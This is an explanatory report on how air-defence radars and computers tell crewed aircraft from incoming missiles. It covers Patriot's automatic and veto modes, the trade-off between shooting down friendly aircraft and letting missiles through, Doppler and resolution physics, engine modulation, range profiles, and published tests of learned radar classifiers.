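# Telling crewed aircraft from incoming missiles by radar, and whether air defence can wait for a human decision

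## What must an air-defence crew decide before it fires?

Air defence stops aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach a city, a base, a ship or an army in the field. On land, the usual unit is a battery, which has a radar, a cabin where a few operators sit at consoles, a generator, and several launchers loaded with interceptor missiles. A warship carries the same equipment, often with a rapid-firing gun as a last resort. The crew has at most a few minutes to act, and only seconds against some weapons.

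Crews almost never see the object itself. They see a *track*, a symbol on a screen that shows the computer's estimate of the object's position and velocity, updated with each new radar detection. Before firing, the crew must classify and identify the track. *Classification* means deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. *Identification* means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The crew needs to make both decisions for aircraft, since a fighter may belong to either side and an airliner to neither. For an incoming missile, classification nearly settles identification, because friendly forces don't fire missiles at the place the crew is defending. So if the computer mislabels a friendly jet as a missile, the crew may never consider whose it is.

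### The objects in the sky

The figures here are round, typical values, and some individual types fall outside them.

| Object | Typical speed | Typical height | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 250–300 m/s on patrol, 600 m/s or more flat out | from just above the ground to 15 km | 15–20 m |
| Airliner | 230–250 m/s in cruise, far less near an airport | 10–12 km in cruise | 35–75 m |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile (flies low over water at a ship) | 250–300 m/s, the fastest about 1,000 m/s | 5–20 m in the last stretch | 4–9 m |
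| Land-attack cruise missile (a small pilotless jet with a warhead) | 200–270 m/s | 30–150 m above the ground | 5–8 m |
| Anti-radiation missile (homes on a radar's own transmissions) | 600–1,200 m/s | starts at an aircraft's height, then dives | about 4 m |
| Short-range ballistic missile (climbs under rocket power, then falls) | 1,000–2,500 m/s | peaks at roughly 50–250 km | 6–12 m |
| One-way drone (crashes into its target) | 40–60 m/s | 100 m to a few km | 2–3.5 m |

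A descending ballistic missile travels much faster and more steeply than any other target. Drones are slower than jets, but light aeroplanes and helicopters fly at similar speeds to drones. Subsonic cruise missiles, airliners and patrolling fighters are hard to tell apart by speed because they all travel at roughly 250 metres a second. Height usually separates them, but not when an airliner is climbing away from a coastal runway or a fighter is flying low. Length would help, but an ordinary search radar shows only a blip with no outline. The radar's best direct measurement of speed comes from the Doppler shift (the change in an echo's frequency that motion causes), which covers only the part of the motion along the line to the radar.

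### One track, from search to assessment

*Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) describes an enemy aircraft launching a missile at a fleet from 100 nautical miles (about 185 kilometres) away. At Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about three minutes. In that time the fleet has to detect it, establish a track, identify the track, judge the threat, choose which ship will fire, pass the order, point a fire-control radar at the target, launch, guide the interceptor, check the result, and fire again if the first shot missed. It has to do the same for every other missile in the attack at the same time.

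The best public account of who does what at each step is the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the Patriot land-based missile system. Its details date from the Cold War and the system has since changed, but the order of the steps applies generally.

Officers make many of their decisions before any track appears. They enter the places to defend and rank them from 1 to 8. They mark out corridors for returning friendly aircraft, areas where nobody should be flying, and areas from which an enemy is likely to come. They also choose the criteria that the computer will apply later, when there may be no time to reconsider them.

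Detection is automatic. The computer steers the radar beam across its sector, and the Army told operators not to change the sector because any change could only reduce coverage. Tracking is mostly automatic too. The computer sets how often the radar revisits each object and sends the track to battalion headquarters, where another computer tries to match it with tracks from neighbouring batteries so that one aircraft does not appear as two. An operator can drop a track or have a match checked again.

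Air-defence systems generally recognise threats by their trajectory and velocity, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The computer on Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These checks don't identify the object, so anything that flies at the ship at the right speed will pass them. SIPRI notes that militaries therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into such systems during operations, to mark out where it is safe to shoot.

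The Patriot computer of 1987 identified aircraft by scoring each radar track. Behaviour that fitted a friendly aircraft, such as keeping to an agreed corridor, added points, and behaviour that fitted an enemy subtracted them. The computer labelled tracks with high enough scores as friends, those with low enough scores as hostile, and the rest as unknown, and it recalculated the scores every few seconds. The Army kept three sets of weights, for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the same flight could be labelled differently depending on which set was in use. Operators could overrule a label by hand, but they could not declare a track a "true friend", the strongest label, which required a valid reply to IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers). The Army preferred automatic scoring because it was quicker and more consistent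 than people and left operators free to look at unusual cases.

Whether a track becomes a target depends on both its label and the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets for the whole sector or for parts of it. Under *weapons hold* the computer engages nothing on its own, though an operator may still fire on a hostile track. Under *weapons tight* the computer may engage hostile tracks, and under *weapons free* it may engage unknown ones as well. Tracks with any kind of friendly label stay off the target list under all three.

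The computer then ranks the remaining tracks. For each one, it works out which defended place is in danger and how long the crew can wait before firing, which is the target's time to arrival minus the interceptor's flight time. If a missile is 90 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to get there, the crew can wait up to 65 seconds. When less than ten seconds of waiting time remained, the Patriot computer raised an alert and moved the track up the queue. It updated the ranking every second, but the operator saw the new order only after pressing a button. A blinking number indicated that the list on the screen was out of date.

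The launch is then authorised, either when a person presses a button or when a countdown runs out. The computer selects a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the interceptor, and sends a last IFF query; a valid coded reply cancels the launch. The radar steers the interceptor by radio command for most of the flight. Near the end, the interceptor's own receiver picks up the target's echo and relays it to the ground, where the computer works out the final corrections. An operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The crew and the computer then assess whether the target is destroyed. If it is not, the sequence starts again with whatever time remains.

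### Approval step, veto and automatic mode

The authorisation step can work in two ways. With an *approval step*, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a *veto*, the system fires unless a person stops it in time. Writers on the subject call the first a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". In *automatic mode*, the system selects and engages targets that meet preset criteria without approval of each shot. People can then control a single shot only through a veto, if they have time to use it.

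Crews of the 1987 Patriot could set the operator's override time from 0 to 30 seconds. The computer kept a target on the display for at least that long before it fired, so a crew that chose zero had no guaranteed time to object.

Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory devised the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and by 2017 SIPRI had counted at least 89 countries with automatic systems in their arsenals. Ship-borne guns are the clearest examples. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the Soviet AK-630M, in service since 1979, which one naval reference describes as needing no human supervision, and the Dutch Goalkeeper, which according to its manufacturer does everything from surveillance to destruction and then picks the next target. On land, the catalogue describes the operator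 of the French Crotale missile system as having only a time-limited veto. Much of this information comes from manufacturers and the defence press, and Watts and Bode warn that the rules under which crews use the systems are mostly unknown, so it is hard to learn how often crews switch on the automatic modes. One of the few rules on record is for Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. SIPRI found that its full automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

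The US Army's own guidance on whether to use Patriot's automatic mode has varied. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than three decades of work on the system, traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to be used at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk was acceptable, but Patriot crews work much lower down, in air full of other traffic. Hawley recalls that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army's manual of February 1987, however, names automatic as the preferred mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The guidance may have changed within those three years, or the two sources may reflect different parts of the Army. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic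 missiles, which Hawley thinks come too fast for a person to approve each engagement.

### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can mistakenly fire on a friendly aircraft (here including neutral airliners), or it can let a missile through. Patriot's designers assigned a different operator to guard against each error. One started and monitored engagements, and the other was responsible for making sure that friendly aircraft did not come under fire.

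Reducing the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft raises the risk of letting a missile through, because the evidence for friends and enemies overlaps. The crew, or the computer, must set how suspicious a target has to look before it is fired on. A more cautious threshold spares some friendly aircraft that look hostile, but also some missiles that look harmless. Switching from *weapons tight* to *weapons free* lowers that threshold, so targets the computer can only call unknown may now be fired on, including both enemies and lost friendly pilots with broken transponders. Waiting for more evidence involves a similar trade-off, because an incoming missile keeps approaching while the crew waits.

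Where a crew should set its threshold for firing depends on the mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none did any damage. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition sorties in those thirty days, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

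Invented error rates can illustrate the effect of that ratio. Suppose a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties it would label about four friendly aircraft as missiles, along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the targets it labelled as missiles would be friendly. Now suppose a stricter test cuts these errors tenfold but also rejects one real missile in ten. The expected number of friendly aircraft fired on falls below one, but about one of the nine missiles gets through. Many commanders in that war would accept the stricter test. If there were ninety missiles, about nine would get through, and those commanders might reject it.

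The Defense Science Board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would be necessary under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, though it expected future wars to be harder than this one, with missiles and aircraft to deal with at once.

After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, and in his view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested against one.

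Better evidence, or more time to collect it, would reduce both errors. Much of the argument over automatic air defence is about how much evidence and time a crew can get. One side holds that a person is too slow to approve each shot, and the other that a machine cannot tell friend from foe. Both claims can be tested. The questions are how reliably a radar and its computer can tell a crewed aircraft from an incoming missile in the time available, and whether a defence can wait for a person's approval when one missile is coming and when fifty are.

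## What does a Doppler radar measure, and why can a jet look like a missile?

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. According to *Introduction to Radar Systems*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory lecture (O'Donnell, 2002), it can observe a target's range, direction, echo size and speed, as well as some features of its shape if the resolution is high enough. A computer uses these measurements, and how they change over time, to label a track as an aircraft or a missile.

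### Range and radial speed

A radar measures a target's range by timing the echo of a pulse. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a time τ comes from a range of cτ/2. Each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of range, so an echo that arrives after 400 microseconds comes from 60 kilometres away.

Speed comes from frequency. If a target flies straight at the radar at v metres a second, the round trip gets shorter by 2v metres every second. That is 2v/λ wavelengths, where λ is the length of the radar's waves, so the receiver picks up that many extra wave cycles each second. This is the Doppler shift:

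f = 2v/λ

A jet flying head-on at 250 m/s produces a Doppler shift of 2 × 250 / 0.1 = 5,000 Hz (5 kHz) on a radar with a 10 cm wavelength, which is common for search. At 3 cm, common for fire control, the shift is 16.7 kHz. A cruise missile flying head-on at the same speed produces the same shifts, because the shift depends only on the wavelength and the object's speed toward the radar.

The v in the formula is the radial speed, the part of the target's motion along the line between it and the radar. A jet flying at 250 m/s at 60 degrees to that line has a radial speed of 250 × cos 60°, or 125 m/s, and its shift at 10 cm falls to 2.5 kHz. A jet crossing at right angles has no shift. A fighter flying at 500 m/s at 60 degrees to the line has the same shift as a cruise missile flying straight at the radar at 250 m/s.

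The tracking computer works out the rest of the motion by comparing successive positions, which takes time because a search radar measures direction relatively poorly. Lecture notes from MIT give the width of a radar beam in radians as roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 5-metre antenna at a wavelength of 10 cm therefore makes a beam 0.02 radians wide, or a kilometre across at a range of 50 km. Suppose the radar can locate a target within that beam to a twentieth of its width, or 50 metres. Two positions taken one second apart then give the sideways speed with an error of about 70 m/s, since both positions have errors. Taking them ten seconds apart reduces the error to about 7 m/s, but a missile flying at 250 m/s comes 2.5 km closer in that time.

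### Resolution

A radar can show two objects as separate only if they are far enough apart. In range, the minimum separation is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. Davis's table in *Radar Frequencies and Waveforms* gives 150 metres at a bandwidth of 1 MHz, 15 metres at 10 MHz and 1.5 metres at 100 MHz.

At a bandwidth of 1 MHz, an 18-metre fighter and a 6-metre cruise missile each fit inside a single 150-metre range cell and show up as one blip. The radar can locate the centre of the blip much more precisely than 150 metres, so a track can be very accurate but carry no information about the target's length. At 100 MHz the fighter's echo would spread over a dozen cells. Such a range profile can help identify the type of object, as can the modulation that turning engine blades add to an echo. Search radars often use narrower bandwidths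 because this keeps a target's whole echo in one cell, where it is easier to detect.

The radar's speed resolution is λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength and T is how long the radar keeps its beam on the target. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a look of 10 milliseconds separates speeds 5 m/s apart, and a look of 100 milliseconds separates speeds 0.5 m/s apart. That is fine enough to show a missile at 600 m/s pulling away from the jet that launched it while both are still in the same range cell. Finer speed resolution doesn't help distinguish a jet from a missile when their speeds match. Long looks also take up the radar's time. A beam one degree wide has to point in 90 directions to sweep a quarter of the horizon. That takes 0.9 seconds at 10 milliseconds a look and 9 seconds at 100, and the radar may have to repeat the sweep at several heights.

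### Pulse rate and ground clutter

*Clutter Rejection* (O'Donnell, 2002) describes another compromise, in the choice of pulse rate. A 10 cm radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second can measure range unambiguously only up to 150 km. An echo from 200 km away returns after the next pulse has left, so it looks like an echo of that later pulse from 50 km.

Speeds become ambiguous too, because a pulsed radar measures the Doppler shift by comparing the phase of each echo (its point in the wave's cycle) with the phase of the one before. A target approaching at 250 m/s moves 25 cm between pulses, which shortens the round trip by 50 cm, exactly five wavelengths. Every echo then arrives at the same phase as the last, as it would from a stationary hillside, so engineers call 250 m/s a blind speed for this radar. Any two speeds that differ by a multiple of 50 m/s look the same to it.

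A radar that sends F pulses a second has an unambiguous range of c/2F and an unambiguous speed span of λF/2, where c is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength. For a 10 cm radar, raising F to 10,000 increases the speed span to 500 m/s but reduces the range to 15 km. The product of the two is always cλ/4, so no single pulse rate gives this radar both a long unambiguous range and a wide unambiguous speed span.

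Radars get round this by sending several bursts of pulses at different rates and finding a speed that fits all the readings. At 1,000 pulses a second, a target that reads as 0 could be approaching at 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 m/s, and so on. At 1,100 pulses a second, the same target reads as 30 m/s, which could also mean 85, 140, 195, 250 or 305 m/s, and so on. The lowest approach speed that fits both readings is 250 m/s, and the next is 800 m/s. The extra bursts take more of the radar's time.

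The ground makes this harder because a low-flying target shares its cell with everything on the surface below it. At 20 km the beam described earlier is 400 metres wide, so a cell 150 metres deep covers 60,000 square metres of fields, buildings and trees. O'Donnell says the unwanted echo, or clutter, is sometimes more than 50 decibels above the target's, which is over 100,000 times stronger.

Doppler processing removes most unwanted echoes, because the ground stands still and the filter can discard everything with a shift near zero. But branches and waves move a little and rain drifts with the wind, so the filter has to discard a band of low speeds, which also removes real targets with low radial speeds. A drone flying at 50 m/s, 60 degrees off the line of sight, has a radial speed of 25 m/s, the same as a car driving straight towards the radar at 90 km/h. O'Donnell describes a processor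 that deletes birds and road traffic after detection, partly based on their speed. Any rule strict enough to remove every car will probably remove some drones too.

Fast aircraft can also vanish from the radar for a while as they fly across its line of sight. The computer may continue the track by predicting the aircraft's position, or drop it and start a new one when the echo returns. The new track lacks the old one's history, which may have been the best evidence that the object was harmless, for example by showing that it had climbed out of an airport ten minutes before.

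### Echo strength

A larger object should return a stronger echo. Engineers express echo strength as a *radar cross section*, the area in square metres that would return the same echo if it caught the radar's power and scattered it equally in all directions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Target Radar Cross Section* gives example values of 1 square metre for a small single-engine aircraft, 6 for a large fighter, 40 for a medium airliner and 100 for a jumbo jet. A common textbook value for a missile is about 0.5 square metres.

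Those single figures don't show how much an aircraft's echo varies with viewing angle. The nose, wing edges, engine inlets, tail and many smaller parts each reflect the radar signal, and their echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on each part's distance from the radar. For example, two reflecting points on the wings might be 10 metres apart, facing a radar with a 10 cm wavelength. If the aircraft turns by a seventh of a degree, the round trip to one point changes by half a wavelength relative to the other, and echoes that reinforced each other now cancel. Radartutorial's *Scattering Mechanisms* puts the total variation at more than 30 decibels, a factor of a thousand.

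Some of the variation is jitter that a radar can average out over many pulses, but averaging doesn't remove the part that depends on which side of the aircraft faces the radar. According to IEEE's *Radar Cross-sections*, an aircraft may return an echo 30 decibels stronger from the side than from the nose. This side-on peak can be narrow. The US Naval Research Laboratory (1953) measured the echo of a B-45 jet bomber from many angles. The median was about 12 square metres excluding directions within five degrees of side-on, and including them roughly tripled the average.

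An object flying towards the radar shows its nose, so the nose-on radar cross section matters most to an air-defence crew. A typical fighter has a nose-on cross section of about 1 square metre, according to the textbook chapter *Antenna RCS Reduction*, and a low-observable aircraft may have only 0.01. A typical missile has about 0.5. Echo strength can't reliably separate a fighter from a missile, because it can vary up to a thousandfold around these values. It separates airliners from missiles more reliably, since an airliner's typical echo is about eighty times as strong as a missile's, but only if the radar has time to average many looks.

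### The features of a track

A classifier can also use how the object flies. The figures in the table are rounded, and "overlap" means values that both aircraft and missiles commonly produce.

| Feature | Where aircraft and missiles overlap | Where they separate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 200–300 m/s (airliners, patrolling fighters, subsonic cruise missiles); around 600 m/s (fighters flat out, the slower anti-radiation missiles) | Above about 1,000 m/s, almost only missiles |
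| Height | Below 150 m (cruise missiles, helicopters, low-flying jets); 5–15 km (most aircraft, anti-radiation missiles after launch) | Above about 30 km, almost only ballistic missiles |
| Climb or dive | Shallow descents | A steep, fast dive that continues towards the ground |
| Acceleration | Close to zero in steady flight | Rocket boost for several seconds; free fall from great height |
| Heading | Straight at the defended place (a missile, an attacker, a friend coming home, an airliner about to land) | Turning away and staying away, which usually means an aircraft |
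| Echo strength | Fighters and missiles seen nose-on | Large airliners |

Ballistic missiles are the easiest to tell from aircraft because they differ in several features at once. A University of Hyderabad thesis by Singh sorts them by range using height, velocity, acceleration and specific energy, the energy of motion and height per kilogram (v²/2 + gh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity). A fighter at 600 m/s and 15 km up has about 330 kilojoules per kilogram, while a missile falling through 30 km at 1,500 m/s has about 1,400. Above most of the atmosphere, the missile is also in free fall, with no engine or wing to alter its path, which no aircraft does for long. It is harder to distinguish at the start of its flight, when it is still low and has not yet gathered speed, but its steep climb and hard acceleration soon make the difference clear.

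A subsonic cruise missile, by contrast, can look much like a jet. At 250 m/s and an altitude of 100 metres, the missile has a specific energy of about 32 kilojoules per kilogram. A jet at the same speed and 300 metres has about 34, and neither is accelerating. If the jet is returning to the base that the battery defends, both are also heading for the same place. An airliner on its final approach is easier to tell apart because it has slowed to 70 or 80 m/s. A fighter may stay fast until it is close to the runway, and by the time it slows down or turns, a missile in its place would be nearly overhead.

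Anti-radiation missiles are hard to tell from fast jets that are losing height. Such a missile speeds up until its motor burns out, then coasts and slows, and its path may be shallow at first. Suppose a fighter is descending at 10 degrees and 500 m/s, so it loses 87 metres of height a second. An anti-radiation missile in a 30-degree dive at 600 m/s loses 300. That difference is large, but if the radar measures height as coarsely as it measured sideways position in the earlier example, one second of tracking gives the descent rate only to within about 70 m/s. That is too coarse to show whether the fighter is descending or flying level. Ten seconds of tracking would be enough, but the missile covers 6 km in that time. A missile that has not yet begun its steep dive would still look like the fighter after ten seconds. Misclassification of this kind contributed to the loss of a British Tornado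 to a Patriot battery in 2003.

Researchers have long tried to identify aircraft by how they fly. Angelova and Mihaylova built a classifier that separates commercial from military aircraft using only radar tracks and known limits on each class's speed. Such limits are better for ruling out a class than for confirming one. An object at 600 m/s isn't an airliner, but one at 240 m/s could be an airliner or a military aircraft. Dästner and colleagues (2021) plotted speed against altitude for many types of aircraft and reported that the relation between the two seems to allow some separation. Their data included no missiles, so the result applies only to telling one kind of aircraft from another.

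The general difficulty is that the *flight envelopes* of different classes, the combinations of speed, height and acceleration each can reach, often overlap. Wei, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Based Joint Tracking and Classification Using Kinematic Measurements*, address this by also using how often each class flies in each part of its envelope. This helps because a jet can fly at 100 metres but rarely does.

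The probability that a fast, low track is a missile depends on the mix of traffic, as does the choice of firing threshold. In an invented example, cruise missiles spend 80 per cent of their tracked time fast and very low, and friendly jets spend half a per cent of theirs that way. At any given moment, a missile is then 160 times as likely as a friendly jet to be flying fast and low. If a thousand friendly jets fly for every missile, the odds are about six to one that such a track is a friendly jet. If commanders have kept friendly aircraft out, so that there is only one jet for every missile, the odds are 160 to one that it is a missile.

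Flight features such as speed and trajectory also take time to collect. A 2023 review, *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, notes that classifying drones by these features needs longer processing and works only at shorter range, because the features aren't a robust signature. Drones also have weak echoes that make detection itself unreliable, so the delay and loss of range should be smaller for a fighter. The radar still needs to track either one for several seconds.

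### What an echo cannot show

O'Donnell's list of what a radar observes doesn't include intent, nationality or crew. A radar can show that a jet is heading for a ship, but not whether the pilot means to attack, is lost or wants to land nearby. Heading and behaviour are clues to intent, and the defending crew has to interpret them using other information, such as flight plans, radio warnings and the state of the war.

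A radar echo doesn't show an aircraft's nationality either. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Soviet-designed Su-27 fighter, and two aircraft of the same type on the same course return the same kind of echo whichever air force owns them. Even a radar that recognised the type perfectly would not show who owned the aircraft, so crews also rely on IFF.

An air-defence radar cannot detect a pilot's body, because an aircraft's echo comes mostly from the metal of its airframe and engines. Air forces convert retired fighters into pilotless targets for weapons tests, and these have the same shape, speed and engine as they did with a pilot. When a computer labels a track "aircraft", an operator can only infer that it has a crew, because most aircraft of that size and speed do.

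## Can finer radar signatures tell an aircraft from a missile?

It is hard to tell a subsonic cruise missile from a low-flying jet, or an anti-radiation missile from a fast jet losing height, using only speed, height and heading. Some radars can also detect an object's engine blades, measure how its reflecting parts are spread along its length, or form an image of it.

### Engine modulation

A jet engine draws in air through rings of blades, and a radar ahead of the aircraft can often detect the front ring through the inlet. The echo rises and falls slightly as each blade passes. If the shaft turns 100 times a second and carries 30 blades, the echo varies 3,000 times a second, which adds lines to the spectrum 3,000 Hz above and below the frequency of the airframe's echo. The blades also differ slightly, so the exact pattern repeats only once per turn, which adds weaker lines 100 Hz apart.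 Dividing 3,000 by 100 gives the number of blades, which narrows down the type of engine.

The radar has to observe the target for longer to separate the fine lines. Two tones 100 Hz apart take 10 milliseconds to drift out of step by one full cycle, and in a much shorter look they merge into one. The target also has to fly steadily during the look. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a jet accelerating towards the radar at 50 m/s² changes its Doppler shift by 10 Hz in 10 milliseconds, which blurs the lines only slightly. In 100 milliseconds the change is 100 Hz, enough to smear neighbouring lines together.

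The radar also has to pulse fast enough to show the engine's lines. At 1,000 pulses a second, exactly three of these blades pass between pulses, so every pulse meets the engine in the same position and the 3,000 Hz lines merge with the airframe's echo. Showing them clearly takes more than 6,000 pulses a second, which limits the unambiguous range to under 25 km.

Engineers have known about this effect for decades. *Doppler Spectral Characteristics of Aircraft Radar Targets at S-Band* records many such lines from propeller aircraft and a strong one from the compressor blades of turbojets. In *JEM modeling and measurement for radar target identification*, Bell and Grubbs (1993) reported that several experimental radars had already identified aircraft this way. They modelled the effect mathematically, partly to shorten the time a radar must spend on each target. Helicopters can be recognised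 by their rotors. *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands* (2026) reports measurements of three military types, each with its own pattern.

A rocket-powered anti-radiation missile has no turning blades, so it produces no engine lines. Clear lines are strong evidence that a fast, descending object is a jet. Missing lines are weaker evidence of a missile, because the radar may be viewing a jet from the side, the inlet may hide the blades, or the echo may be too faint. If a radar picks up lines from nine jets in ten, a rocket-powered missile is ten times as likely as a jet to show no lines. If it picks them up from only half, the missile is twice as likely to show none.

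Most subsonic cruise missiles have jet engines, but these are smaller and spin much faster than those of crewed aircraft. A shaft turning 500 times a second with 20 blades would put the main lines 10,000 Hz from the airframe's echo. This wider spacing could distinguish the missile from an aircraft if the radar's pulse rate is high enough and the small engine returns enough signal.

### Range profiles and images

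A range profile shows how strongly each slice of the target's length reflects. It requires a wide bandwidth more than a long observation time. With a bandwidth of 150 MHz, each slice is 1 metre deep, so a 15-metre jet flying straight at the radar covers about fifteen slices and a 6-metre missile about six.

The radar measures only the target's extent along the radar's line of sight, and this extent changes as the target turns. The table assumes wingspans of 10 metres for the jet and 2.5 metres for the missile, and treats the wings as a straight bar across the middle of the body.

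| Angle off the nose | Cells across the jet | Cells across the missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15 | 6 |
| 30° | 13 | 5 |
| 60° | 9 | 3 |
| 90° | 10 | 2–3 |

Seen from the same angle, the jet looks at least two and a half times as long as the missile. But a jet seen 60 degrees off its nose looks about as long as an 8-metre cruise missile seen head-on, so telling them apart by length requires the viewing angle. The radar can estimate this angle from the track's heading, but that takes time. In the earlier tracking example, the estimated heading of a 250 m/s target would be off by about 16 degrees after one second and by under 2 degrees after ten.

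The peaks within a profile are much less stable than its length. When a jet points at the radar, both wings fall in the same range cells, so the height of the peak they produce changes with even a slight turn, as the total echo does. A classifier that relies on individual peaks therefore needs examples from many angles.

Radar can also form a two-dimensional image if the target turns relative to it. One wingtip approaches slightly faster than the other, so the radar can separate them sideways by their Doppler shifts. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the target must turn about 0.9 degrees for the radar to separate points 1 metre apart. A jet crossing at 250 m/s, 20 km away, turns that much in 1.2 seconds. A target coming straight in barely turns, so imaging works worst on the tracks that most concern the crew. Observing the target from several places can partly make up for this. Lee, Kim and Chung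 (2024), in *Two-Dimensional Scattering Center Estimation for Radar Target Recognition*, combine range profiles from different angles to locate a target's main reflecting points in two dimensions.

### How learned classifiers perform

Engineers build a learned classifier by collecting echoes from known objects and having a program adjust the numbers inside a network until its answers match the labels. The network then gives a new echo a score for each class on its list, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The input can be a range profile, a spectrum with engine lines, the track's motion or a combination of these.

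In March 2026, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab tested how much it helps to give a classifier the viewing angle along with the profile, in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*. They used measured profiles of ships, and profiles of ten types of military vehicle computed from radar images. On a set of 100 ships, their best network identified the right ship from a single profile 64 per cent of the time without the angle and 74 per cent with it. With a sequence of profiles, the angle raised accuracy from 65 to 96 per cent. They warn that some of that gain may come from the network using the angle itself to identify ships, since certain ships may have appeared mostly at certain angles. On a second set with more even coverage of angles, accuracy rose from 80 to 91 per cent.

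The ships were broadcasting their identities and positions by radio. Brient and colleagues also estimated the angle from the past positions in those broadcasts, with a typical error of a few degrees, and kept most of the gain. An air-defence radar that had to measure the positions itself, and had tracked a jet for only one second, would do worse. The idea should also apply to aircraft, whose profiles depend on angle too, but Brient and colleagues did not test any.

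Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model for High-Resolution Range Profile Target Recognition*, measured ten types of airliner at a bandwidth of 400 MHz, which gives range cells about 40 cm deep. One part of their network learns from the whole profile, while another reduces it to at most 32 peaks, each with a position and a strength. The combined network identified 93.6 per cent of the test profiles correctly. It had most trouble with two versions of the Airbus A330, 58.8 and 63.6 metres long, and mistook the longer for the shorter in 16.5 per cent of cases. A 15-metre jet and a 6-metre missile differ far more than those two airliners do, which is a good reason to expect range profiles to help air defence tell them apart.

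But all the airliners flew the same route, so the network was trained and tested on nearly the same viewing angles. The signal was also strong, typically about 100 times the noise (20 decibels). When Xia and colleagues added noise to the test profiles, accuracy fell to 81 per cent at 10 decibels and 52 per cent at 0, where signal and noise are equal. A missile's echo is roughly one-eightieth as strong as an airliner's, so at the same distance the same radar would receive a missile's profile at about 1 decibel.

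The echo grows sixteenfold when the range halves, so the crew could wait for a stronger one, but a missile flying at 250 m/s would take 80 seconds to close from 40 km to 20 km. Observing the target for longer would also strengthen the signal. Telling a jet from a missile may need less signal than telling ten airliners apart, so the 52 per cent does not predict performance in air defence.

Simulated data can make a classifier look better than it will be in use. Bi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to see in radar*, tested the same methods on simulated profiles of 12 similar aircraft types and on measured profiles of three real ones. With 20 examples of each type, a conventional classifier scored 98 per cent on the simulated profiles and 84 per cent on the measured ones. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, fell from 86 to 57 per cent. Neither test involved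 training a classifier on simulated profiles and then trying it on measured ones, as a defence would have to do with a missile it had only modelled.

None of these tests includes a missile. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, classified both missiles and aircraft, but by motion and echo strength, without range profiles or engine lines. They simulated 500 tracks for each of eight classes, including fighters, airliners, helicopters and air-to-air missiles, as a combat aircraft would observe them. Their program updates its classification each second by combining new evidence with old. It was right 88 per cent of the time overall, and it labelled more than 95 per cent of the missile tracks correctly from the first second.

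The rules that generated the tracks probably explain much of the success with missiles. Simulated missiles climbed at 100 to 200 m/s and fighters at 2 to 110 m/s, so their ranges barely overlapped. Airliners and bombers both flew at 75 to 105 m/s, and the classifiers often confused them. When the evidence conflicted, the program could label a track "bomber or airliner", and whole-track scoring counted that label as correct for either. This is better than a wrong guess, but a crew would still have to find out which it was. The test also had no cruise missiles or anti-radiation missiles, so it provides little evidence about the two hard pairs.

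### What a classifier has not seen

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give an unfamiliar object one of the names on it. If the list holds five fighters and three missiles, the classifier could label a new type of missile as a fighter, with a high score. Researchers are working on networks that can label objects "unknown", but a network strict enough to reject every unfamiliar object will also reject some familiar targets seen at odd angles or in heavy noise.

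Adding the new type later is difficult because a network retrained only on new classes tends to overwrite what it learned about the old ones, as Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) explain in *P-SER*. Their method keeps a shared core and adds a small module for each batch of new classes. On simulated and measured radar profiles of ships, it did better than the methods they compared it with, without storing the old examples. An air-defence network would face the same overwriting problem whenever a new missile appeared.

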